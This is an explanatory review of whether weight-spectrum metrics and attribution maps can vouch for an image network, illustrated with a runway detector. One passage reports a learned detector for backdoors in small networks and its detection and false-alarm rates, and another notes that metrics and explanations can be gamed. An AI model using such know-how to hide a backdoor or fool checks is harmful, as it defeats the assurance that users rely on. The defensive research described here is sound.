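Stable rank is the best single predictor of overall success on the images. The generalisation gap alone explained 43% of the variation in overall success on the images, and adding the logarithm of stable rank raised this to 82%. For the table data, the same addition raised it from 38% to 62%. Preen and Smith did not test these fits on new networks.

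Layer size is the likely confounder because it affects stable rank and ranged from 512 to 4,096 units here. Preen and Smith suggest that stable rank was mainly a proxy for capacity, and Yang and colleagues found a similar effect of matrix size. Stable rank also did not reliably identify the networks most vulnerable on the strict test. It scored 0.67 on the images and 0.29 on the table data, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. α was more consistent, at 0.75 and 0.74. Preen and Smith do not claim that any spectral property causes leakage.

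### Learned readers of weights

Researchers can train a second model to predict a network's properties from its weights, instead of choosing a metric in advance. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) did this in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, using 120,000 image classifiers of just under 5,000 weights each. They summarised each network in 56 numbers, such as the mean, variance and percentiles of the weights in each layer. A predictor trained on these numbers explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy among networks outside its training set.

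That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the collection covered a huge range of quality, including many networks that had barely learned anything. The training settings alone explained 92% to 94%. When Unterthiner and colleagues applied a predictor to networks trained on a different data set, it still ranked them fairly well, with τ between 0.60 and 0.80, but its predicted accuracies could be far off. On 216 much larger networks, τ fell to between 0.28 and 0.59, depending on width. Ranking those networks by training accuracy worked better, with τ between 0.64 and 0.83, but requires the training data.

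Later work has built larger collections, or "model zoos", which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes as the field's empirical foundation. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) criticises most existing tests for using small, simple networks very unlike those used in practice, and adds collections with models of up to 86 million parameters. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) warns that predictions can be unreliable for architectures and data on which they have not been evaluated.

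In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about another network's weights, such as whether it has dead neurons or has learned a shortcut. They wanted to find backdoors, hidden rules that make a network produce an attacker's chosen output when a trigger appears in the input. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. The networks used to train the model had harmless defects, such as added noise or amplified weights, but no backdoors.

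The test set had 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors. On a standard type of backdoor, the reader detected 94% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. Its overall score was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. On a mixture of four types, including some designed to evade detection, its score fell to 0.81. Within this mixture, the best hand-made statistic did slightly better than the reader on the standard type (0.93 against 0.89). On a faint backdoor, it scored 0.45 and the reader scored 0.77.

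A false-alarm rate of 20% is a serious problem if backdoors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 networks had one, the reader would flag about nine of them along with 198 clean networks, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct. The networks were also tiny, with about 2,000 parameters, not many more than the 1,500 weights in the runway network's final layer. Kabra and colleagues call scaling up the main open challenge. They did not test whether a smaller detector with the same training would do as well as a language model.

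### Ranking versions of the runway network

Suppose the runway developers train 20 versions of their network with the same architecture and images, changing only the learning rate and the length of training. Based on the correlational studies, they have some reason to expect versions with a lower average α to have smaller corner errors. After checking the ranking on labelled runway images, the developers could use α to decide which versions to test first.

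These correlations could not justify a pass mark, such as an α below 6, because a rank correlation depends only on order. Adding 2 to every α in a collection would leave τ unchanged, so τ cannot be used to set the limits of an acceptable range. The best of the 20 versions might still miss the two-pixel requirement. For a single network from a supplier, there may be no comparable group to rank it against.

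A high τ would also not justify lowering α directly. Longer training might reduce both α and the corner error without α affecting the error, and only experiments that alter the weights can distinguish this from a causal effect of α.

The correlations also depend on the test data used to measure accuracy. The studies of α used photographs, house numbers, text and tables, and the evidence for the final-layer free energy is similar. None of these studies measured errors on images of runways in low sun or on inputs at the edge of an operational design domain.

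## Controlled experiments on layer diagnostics

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing about a network and measure what else changes. WeightWatcher's developers have mostly changed the training and measured the effects on weight spectra and test accuracy. Their critics have changed the weights themselves, which is a better test of whether α matters, because a training setting can affect accuracy in several ways.

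### The batch-size experiment

Martin and Mahoney reported an early experiment of this kind in 2018. They trained MiniAlexNet, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and varied only the batch size, the number of examples the training algorithm averages over each time it adjusts the weights. They tried nine sizes, from 500 down to 2.

With batches of 250 or more, the first fully connected layer still had a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum. At 100, some eigenvalues extended past the upper edge, at 32 they formed separate spikes, and at 2 the spectrum looked heavy-tailed. Changing only the batch size took the layer through all five of the theory's healthy patterns, and test accuracy generally rose as the batches got smaller and the spectrum became less random.

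Martin and Mahoney concluded that small batches help networks generalise because they build stronger correlations into the weights. But batch size could affect the spectrum and the accuracy separately. It also changes the number of adjustments to the weights: one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 100 adjustments with batches of 500 and 25,000 with batches of 2. Training accuracy also fell once the batches were larger than about 100, so the large-batch networks may simply have been underfitted. The experiment tracked stable rank and a similar measure instead of α, so it doesn't support particular limits on α, such as 2 and 6.

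### Generalisation that collapses late

Grokking is delayed generalisation. A network fits its training examples perfectly, does poorly on test examples for a long time, and then quickly improves on them. In their February 2026 paper, Prakash and Martin ran two standard grokking experiments for much longer than usual. Test accuracy eventually collapsed, although training accuracy stayed perfect.

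The first experiment used a network with two hidden layers, trained on only 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Its starting weights were eight times their usual size, and it trained without weight decay for ten million steps in batches of 200, so it saw each image about two million times. Test accuracy peaked after roughly a million steps and ended at about 50%. In the second experiment, a one-layer transformer learned modular addition, in this case finding the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7.

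Prakash and Martin exaggerate when they describe both collapses as a return to chance. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right and less than 1% of the sums. The table also includes a repeat of the digit experiment with the starting weights multiplied by four.

| Experiment | Measurement | Before generalising | Around the peak | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, weights × 8 | Average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
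| | Traps in first and second layers | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 7.5 and 1 |
| Digits, weights × 4 | Test accuracy | 49% | 89% | 62% |
| | Average α | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| | Traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Modular addition | Test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| | Average α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| | Traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

Correlation traps give the clearer signal, since all three experiments show none up to the peak and several after the collapse. Four other measures, including the overall size of the weights and the share of inactive neurons, did not clearly indicate the collapse.

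The results for α are harder to interpret. In the digit networks it falls below 2, which the theory treats as a sign of overfitting. In modular addition it rises from 2.0 to 3.9, almost back to its value before the network generalised. Applying the limits of 2 and 6 to each layer gives worse results. Around the peak, when accuracy was 97%, four of the eight layers were below 2, which would have raised doubts about the network. After accuracy collapsed to 68%, all eight were within the range, so an engineer relying on these limits would not have noticed a problem.

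Prakash and Martin warn that the late α values may be unreliable because traps interfere with the fit. They treat a departure from 2 in either direction as the warning sign. This criterion covers both tasks, but it would also have flagged the first digit network at its best, when its average α was 2.9.

The average α of 2.9 at peak accuracy also fits poorly with the prediction that layers generalise best at α = 2. Prakash and Martin suggest that a small data set slows the layers down, so that traps have already formed by the time α reaches 2. If so, α = 2 is a poor guide to when to stop training. The average fell to 1.1 by the end, passing 2 after the peak, so stopping when it reached 2 would have missed the best version of the network.

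They call α an early warning, but they also report that it fell below 2 just after test accuracy dropped. The traps appeared as the drop began. Both signals therefore detected the collapse more than they predicted it, although detection is still useful to someone without test data.

It is less certain that the traps caused the collapse. Prakash and Martin drew the first layer's most amplified direction as an image, which changed from noise to a smooth ring at peak accuracy and then to a shape like an 8. They interpret this as memorisation of particular training examples. With a little weight decay, test accuracy fell only slightly after its peak, and the first layer had two traps instead of 7.5. This is consistent with the traps causing the collapse, but weight decay could have limited both independently. The second layer had one trap with or without weight decay, so a trap can exist in a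 network that has lost little accuracy.

Martin and Hinrichs allow that unusually large eigenvalues could either disrupt learning or result from its failure. The removal test in Prakash and Martin's later paper is a more direct way to decide between these explanations.

In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), Prakash and Martin presented α as the measure that predicted the collapse, but by February 2026 they were calling traps the primary signal and α the secondary one. Because they made this change as results came in, the trap count needs testing on networks that did not influence the choice.

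### Rescaling without changing the output

Mason-Williams and colleagues take the opposite approach. They look for changes that leave a network's behaviour the same and check whether the metrics stay the same too. If a metric changes while the behaviour does not, it cannot reliably measure how good the network is.

Their theorem uses a property of ReLU. For any positive number b, ReLU(bz) = b ReLU(z), so multiplying one layer's weights by b and dividing the next layer's by b cancels out:

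(1/b)W₂ ReLU(bW₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x).

In the hand-sized network, the first layer turns the input (2, 1) into 3 and 1. With b = 10, it produces 30 and 10, but the second matrix is divided by 10, so it still produces 6 and −1 and all later values stay the same. However, the first layer's eigenvalues grow by a factor of b², or 100, and the second layer's shrink by the same factor.

Anyone can therefore choose b to push a layer's spectral norm, Frobenius norm or weighted-alpha term above or below any given value without changing any output. Mason-Williams and colleagues add that the same conclusion holds for averages over the layers, but this is not always true. The average logarithm of the spectral norm does not change, because the logarithm rises in one layer by as much as it falls in the other. Average weighted alpha does change unless the two layers have the same α. If their α values are 3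 and 4, b = 10 raises the first layer's term by 6 and lowers the second's by 8, so the average over the two layers falls by 1.

The theorem does not apply to α or stable rank, because both depend only on ratios of eigenvalues and the factor b² cancels.

However, α is unaffected by this rescaling only because every neuron in the layer gets the same factor. ReLU also allows a different factor for each neuron. In the hand-sized network, multiplying only the first row of the first matrix by 10 and dividing the first column of the second matrix by 10 leaves every output the same but changes the first layer's eigenvalues from 1 and 1 to 100 and 1. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, suitable factors could change the shape of the tail and therefore α. Mason-Williams and colleagues do not use this argument and say that their case against α is empirical.

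### Replacing a trained layer with an untrained one

The experiments replace the weights of one layer at a time and leave the rest of the trained network unchanged. Resetting returns the layer to the weights it had before training. Re-randomising gives it new random weights drawn from the same distribution as those initial weights. A layer is called robust if the network still works after the replacement, and critical if it does not.

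The main test used 100 networks trained on MNIST, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. The table gives the average fall in accuracy in percentage points.

| Layer | Reset to starting weights | Fresh random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 86.8 |

Resetting any layer after the first to its starting weights lowers accuracy by 1.4 to 7 points, while giving any layer fresh random weights lowers it to chance. A likely reason is that the other layers adapted to those particular starting weights, and training did not move the layer far from them. The signs of the weights also seem to matter, since giving the fresh random weights the signs of the original starting weights restored some of the network's accuracy.

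The values of α were similar after both kinds of replacement because the starting weights and the fresh weights are random draws from the same distribution, so no statistic calculated from that layer alone could reliably distinguish them. The result still shows a limitation of WeightWatcher, which analyses each layer separately even though accuracy depends on how well a layer fits its neighbours.

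Mason-Williams and colleagues then re-randomised layers in larger public models, ten times per layer. Spearman's rank correlation between α and accuracy was 0.006 for ResNet34, −0.036 for a vision transformer (ViT), −0.038 for GPT2 and −0.134 for GPT2-Large. Many layers could be re-randomised with little loss of accuracy. In the vision transformer, re-randomising one attention layer lowered accuracy from 79.1% to an average of about 77.5% or 77.8%, depending on the type of layer. The average α of these random layers was 13 or 18, far above the recommended range.

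They also tested the range of 2 to 6 as a pass mark, counting a replacement as successful if the model stayed within 10% of its original accuracy. The headings in their published results appear to be mixed up. For instance, they give a "true positive rate" of 71% for GPT2, but only seven of its replacement layers had an α in the range, far too few to include 71% of the successes. The figures do add up if 71% is the share of those seven that succeeded. On that reading, the success rates are:

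| Model | α between 2 and 6 | α outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST networks | 44% | 39% |
| ResNet34 | 0% | 2% |
| Vision transformer | 100% | 84% |
| GPT2 | 71% | 90% |
| GPT2-Large | 88% | 97% |

Being inside the range has no consistent advantage. For the large models, the first column is also based on few cases, from seven for GPT2 to 25 for ResNet34.

### Training with α held fixed

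Another experiment controls α during training. Any weight matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V set directions and Σ holds the factors by which the layer stretches its input along them. The eigenvalues depend only on Σ, so Mason-Williams and colleagues chose Σ to give a particular α, froze it, and trained only U and V. They trained ten MNIST networks with α in each of the ranges 2–6, 10–12 and 18–20.

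The networks with α held at 18 to 20 reached 90.2%, and the other two groups did not differ meaningfully from them. A network therefore does not need an α in the recommended range to generalise on this task, and having one brought no measurable benefit.

In a related experiment, they started every stretch factor at 1 and varied which parts of the matrices they trained. Training only the directions gave 95.5% accuracy, and training everything gave 97.5%. Training only the stretch factors gave 37.2%, even though those networks had the lowest average α of the three groups. Their average was about 10, compared with 34 when everything was trained. Most of the learning was evidently in the directions, which α does not measure.

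The spectrum can still affect accuracy, even if α is a poor summary of the effect. Allowing the stretch factors to learn as well reduced the error rate from 4.5% to 2.5%, a large improvement for a safety engineer. Freezing Σ to hold α constant also left the networks well short of the 96.8% that ordinary training achieved.

Networks that began with a higher α tended to finish with a higher one, so the usual range of 2 to 6 in trained models may partly reflect how developers normally choose starting weights. Networks that began with an average α between 1 and 3 failed to generalise. This gives some support to the warning about very heavy tails, although part of that interval lies inside the recommended range.

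### How far the critique reaches

The replacements preserve the network's function only approximately. Resetting layer 4 lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, the smallest drop in the experiment, but this raises the error rate from 3.2% to 4.6%, an increase of more than 40%. The loss also rises by 0.32. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, the geometric mean of the probability that the network assigns to the correct digit falls by about 27%. A developer who relied on the network's confidence scores would notice the difference. The neuron-by-neuron rescaling avoids this objection because it preserves every output exactly.

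Another objection is that normal training does not produce a network with one untrained layer. WeightWatcher would usually correctly classify such a layer as under-trained, but it does not follow that the network is poor. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that some very well-trained models have layers with a high α, and that nobody fully understands why.

This also weakens the evidence from the near-zero correlations. All the replacement layers in that comparison were random, so α differed between draws for the same layer only by chance. There is no reason to expect such differences to predict accuracy, even if α is informative about trained layers.

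Mason-Williams and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call these metrics "unrelated to performance or training". In their MNIST networks, the trained 512 by 512 layers had an average α of about 4.2, while the median for random layers of the same size was 9.0, so training clearly lowered α. Their experiments also leave open whether α can rank normally trained networks by performance, since α could track performance without affecting it. The evidence for such rankings comes from the model collections and has to be judged separately.

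The critique still matters for assurance because suppliers compress networks, merge them and replace parts of them after training. A metric that works only on unmodified networks may not be valid for the version in the aircraft. Also, if a regulator set a pass mark for α, a supplier could rescale neurons until the network passed.

*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* examines what happens when researchers delete the largest directions in a layer's weights. Damage from such a deletion shows that the network uses those directions, but not that α measures how well the layer learned.

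WeightWatcher's developers do not seem to have published a reply as of early December 2026. A shorter version of the critique, *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant*, appeared at a workshop in 2025, but Prakash and Martin do not cite it in their February paper. The free-energy theory of Wilson and colleagues, which Mahoney co-wrote, came out a month before the full critique, so it cannot be a reply to it.

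### The value of a warning or an all-clear

If WeightWatcher reports an α of 9 for one layer of the runway network, the layer may never have trained properly, perhaps because almost no gradient reached it or because someone loaded the wrong file. These faults are worth checking for, and the test takes little compute. However, it can miss an untrained layer, since about 17% of random 512 by 512 layers and 8% of random 768 by 768 layers had an α between 2 and 6. Even if the layer is untrained, the corner estimates could still be nearly as good as before, as the vision transformer's accuracy was. Checking whether they are requires labelled runway images.

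An α below 2 together with several traps deserves more attention, especially late in a long training run on few images. The developers should compare the current network with an earlier saved version on held-out images rather than reject it on the warning alone. Prakash and Martin found many layers with α below 2, as well as traps, in OpenAI's language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suggest that these anomalies could harm performance in unpredictable ways, but did not test this. The rate of false alarms among ordinary, useful networks is unknown.

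A clean result is less informative than a warning. All eight layers of the modular-addition network were inside the range after the network had lost almost a third of its accuracy. A trap count of zero is not reassuring by itself either, because the same network had no traps when its test accuracy was 40%.

WeightWatcher may also skip the layer that matters most. Replacing the weights in the vision transformer's last layer with random ones reduced its accuracy from 79.1% to 0.1%. In the runway network, WeightWatcher would skip the last layer, which predicts the positions of the runway's corners.

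## Controlled experiments on attribution methods

The theorems about attribution do not show whether a map would reveal a fault in an ordinary trained network. Researchers test this on cases where they already know the right answer, which they usually create by damaging a network or planting a fault in its training data.

### Scrambling the weights

If a map explains a trained network, it should change when random numbers replace the trained weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by randomising the layers of trained image classifiers one after another, from the output down to the input, and comparing the map at each stage with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

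The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomized. This method is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. An engineer who saw a crisp runway outline in such a map would learn that the image contains a runway, but not whether the network had used it.

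With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized if the signs were kept, but stayed high if absolute values were used. Both methods multiply by the input (or its distance from the baseline), so the image's structure remains visible in the map whatever the weights are. Displaying only absolute values therefore hides the signs, which are the part of the map that depends most on the weights.

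### Objections to the scoring

Some researchers later used the test to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that it cannot support a ranking, partly because noisy maps score well. Researchers often compare the maps from before and after randomisation using the structural similarity index (SSIM), where a low value counts as good. If two maps have the same mean and variance, SSIM is roughly their patch-by-patch correlation. Two maps of independent random noise would therefore score about 0, which is close to the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which could partly explain why the plain gradient does well on the test.

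The other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to grass, no classifier built on them can, and a faithful map should give the grass low scores both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one neuron is ten times as active as another, and both feed into a neuron with random weights. When the stronger one makes a positive contribution, the weaker one's contribution is larger only about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, where skip connections carry signals past each block of layers, randomising one layer left the outputs largely unchanged, so a faithful map should also stay largely unchanged.

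Binder and colleagues also replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies. The network's confidence fell further with regions chosen by guided backpropagation or several versions of LRP than with regions chosen by the gradient or integrated gradients. Five of the six authors helped invent LRP, so they have an interest in this comparison, but the argument about noise does not depend on it. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights, and recommend the test only as a pass-or-fail check.

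Whether a method fails can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested guided backpropagation on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and the method passed. A pass is also weak evidence, because a map of random noise would pass if the software seeded its random number generator with the model's weights.

### Planted faults

A more practical test is to plant a shortcut and check whether attribution finds it. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports success with classifiers that take an image and a text together. Its method estimates how much each prediction depended on the image and how much on the text, and flags predictions whose split is unusual for that model. On a data set of handwritten digits, a planted marker raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%. The flags separated shortcut-driven predictions from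 the others almost perfectly, with scores of 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on chest X-rays, where 0.5 is chance. A SHAP-based method did about equally well.

The pools were small, with at most 15 inputs per group for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. The method also needs reference inputs that show the model's usual behaviour. If most of those inputs contained the shortcut, relying on it would look normal.

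In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, in which the tester does not know what to look for. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class. To test each network, they added the planted signal to images it had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if its answer switched to the class trained with the signal more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

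The table shows how closely maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A value of 1 means the two maps are identical, and values above 0.75 count as high. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
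| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A tester who knows about the tag and has tagged images will usually see it highlighted. But on the dog photographs, the maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly for networks that ignored it as for networks that relied on it, and the plain gradient highlighted it slightly more strongly for those that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it. The maps distinguished the two kinds of network better on the hand X-rays, particularly with integrated gradients.

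If the tester has only images without the tag, no map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues looked for other signs of the fault by comparing the maps of faulty and normal networks on clean images, and concluded that it would go unnoticed. Their figures are less clear, because the maps did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 on hand X-rays. However, two sound networks trained separately might also produce different maps, and an engineer rarely has a sound copy for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some methods may reveal unknown faults when researchers compare faulty and clean networks. When the fault involved a blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even if the tester knew about the blur.

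Auditing a whole data set may work better than inspecting individual attribution maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions and ranks the regions by their attribution scores across the data. It then compares the tested network's ranking with those of two other networks, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict a suspect attribute, which the auditor must name in advance.

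### Parts with a known effect

Computer-generated images let researchers check every score on an attribution map, not just whether the map highlights one planted object. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) used silhouettes of artificial birds made from six parts, such as beak, wings and tail. The training data included birds with missing parts, so removing a part did not produce an unfamiliar input. The correct score for each part was the change in the network's output when that part was removed. They also converted the birds' outlines into time series and built a separate test with tabular data.

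The figures below measure the overlap between each method's scores and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. RISE scores pixels by hiding random areas of the input.

| Method | Bird images | Time series | Table data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
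| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |

The gradient's near-perfect result on table data is weaker evidence than it appears, because the correct score was the effect of lowering one feature by a hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP measured differences from a baseline of zero, so their lower results do not show that they measured those differences badly. Kernel SHAP's failure on time series may come from treating each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature.

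The bird images are stronger evidence against current methods because removing a part is a change that users care about, and no method had an overlap above 0.38. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), another controlled benchmark on table data, also found that no method was best throughout.

### Deletion, retraining and unfamiliar inputs

Relevant and irrelevant pixels are harder to separate in real photographs. A deletion test blanks out the pixels with the highest attribution scores and measures how much the network's accuracy falls. A better attribution map should cause a larger fall, but the network was not trained on images with so many blank pixels, and its accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

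Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this problem. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed for the task, so most of the original drop came from their unfamiliar look.

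ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests an attribution method by deleting its highest-scoring pixels from the training and test images, training five new networks and measuring their accuracy. By this standard, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than deleting pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores from noisy copies of an image before averaging them, did much better.

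The problem with retraining is that it tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose a runway detector uses only the threshold stripes, although the edge lines are equally informative. A perfect map would highlight the stripes. If engineers delete the stripes and retrain, the new network can learn to use the edge lines, so accuracy stays high and the perfect map scores poorly. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) points out that retraining does not directly assess the original explanation of a particular input.

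The shape of the deleted area can also carry information about the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. For example, a runway-shaped hole would still suggest a runway. Their alternative, ROAD, reduces this leak and avoids retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. Problems remain, since *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurring a map usually improves its score, although blurring adds no information about the network.

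Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another reason for the poor results under ROAR. Deleting pixels from the highest score downwards leaves those with large negative scores in place. Fur might score negatively for "dog" because it favours "wolf" even more, but a retrained network can still use it to recognise dogs. When Cai and colleagues ranked pixels by absolute score in one example with integrated gradients, accuracy fell 6% below the result for random deletion, so the method beat chance. This explanation fits the supplementary results of Hooker and colleagues, in which squaring the scores, and so removing their sign, moved all three basic methods from worse than random to slightly better.

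Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring pixels, delete the rest and retrain. Hooker and colleagues had tried this and found that it hardly separated good methods from bad ones. A newer approach, in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), avoids blank pixels by regenerating the input without the suspected content, and uses random deletions of the same size as a control.

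### Disagreement on the same input

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods on table, text and image data. One network predicted from seven features whether a defendant was at high risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants. On news sentences, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on superpixels, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels. Sarpong and Commey report a median correlation below 0.5 for this study.

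On the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient × input, but the two pairs strongly disagreed with each other. This suggests that much of the conflict arises because the two pairs measure different things. Agreement between methods does not strongly confirm an attribution, because methods that use the same baseline or superpixels can make the same mistake.

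Practitioners have no settled way to deal with disagreements between attribution methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements at work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no solution.

LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on random samples, so each can also give different scores for the same input when run again. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. Consistent results can also be misleading. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME named the same top feature almost every time across 27 similarly accurate models of wine quality from two different families, while SHAP's results varied more between models. Both methods failed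 about 14% of the applicable checks on whether their scores reflected how pairs of models respond to a changed feature.

### Trials with people

Even an accurate attribution map may not help its reader. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that clinicians generally rate these maps as understandable and trustworthy, but that the most rigorous trials are less favourable. In one trial, 35 neurosurgeons made the right diagnosis 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad map to the prediction raised this only to 88.5%. When an explanation led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

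*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a larger benefit. Adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), although accuracy improved for only 34 of them and fell for 20. The explanations were designed to resemble a dermatologist's own, so the result may not apply to ordinary saliency maps.

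Explanations can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved logic puzzles first alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with an explanation of that answer. Accuracy rose when they saw the answer and levelled off when they saw the explanation, whereas confidence rose only with the explanation. A pilot would be worse off if a heat map made them trust a position estimate more without helping them spot a wrong one.

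Other trials ask people to predict what a model will do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which participants studied a few of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its answers on seven new images. Their predictions were less accurate with uninformative explanations than with none. Many people also have trouble understanding the maps. *CoAX* (2026) recruited 335 participants for a prediction task and excluded another 165 after a simple comprehension check, so its results describe people who understand such explanations better than average.

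Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people can catch a planted fault. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for faulty classifiers was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible spurious features. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifiers. The only group with a median as low as 2 had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that tests whether a network depends on a concept the user names.

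The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cautions that many such studies rely on crowd workers and unrealistic AI systems. None of the trials above tested pilots or certification engineers.

### Suspicious maps and clean maps

If several maps for the runway network give high scores to a building beside the runway, engineers have good reason to investigate, although the dog photographs show that it could be a false alarm. They can edit the building out, fill the gap with natural-looking ground and measure how far the predicted corners move. If the corners move by more than two pixels, and similar edits elsewhere in the image have no such effect, the engineers have direct evidence that the network depends on the building, whether or not the maps were accurate. If the corners stay in place, the network may have ignored the building, or another cue may have made up for its loss.

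Even if several hundred maps show high scores only on the runway, the network may still have such faults. The misleading building might not appear in any of the test images, or the fault might involve haze or blur, which are hard to detect from maps. A developer can also deliberately build a model whose LIME and SHAP explanations are misleading, so an assessor should not rely on a supplier's maps alone.

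Developers can make a clean result more informative by planting known shortcuts in copies of the runway network and counting how many their reviewers find without being told what to look for. If the reviewers find 18 out of 20, the developers can report that detection rate in the assurance case for visible shortcuts of the kinds planted. The rate would still provide little evidence about kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

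## Case reports from image recognition, medicine and aviation

Case reports describe faults that arose by accident, rather than faults planted for an experiment. Researchers often call such accidental faults Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

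### A source tag on pictures of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) compares two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a pretrained deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image's local patterns in one long list of numbers. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as horses and cars.

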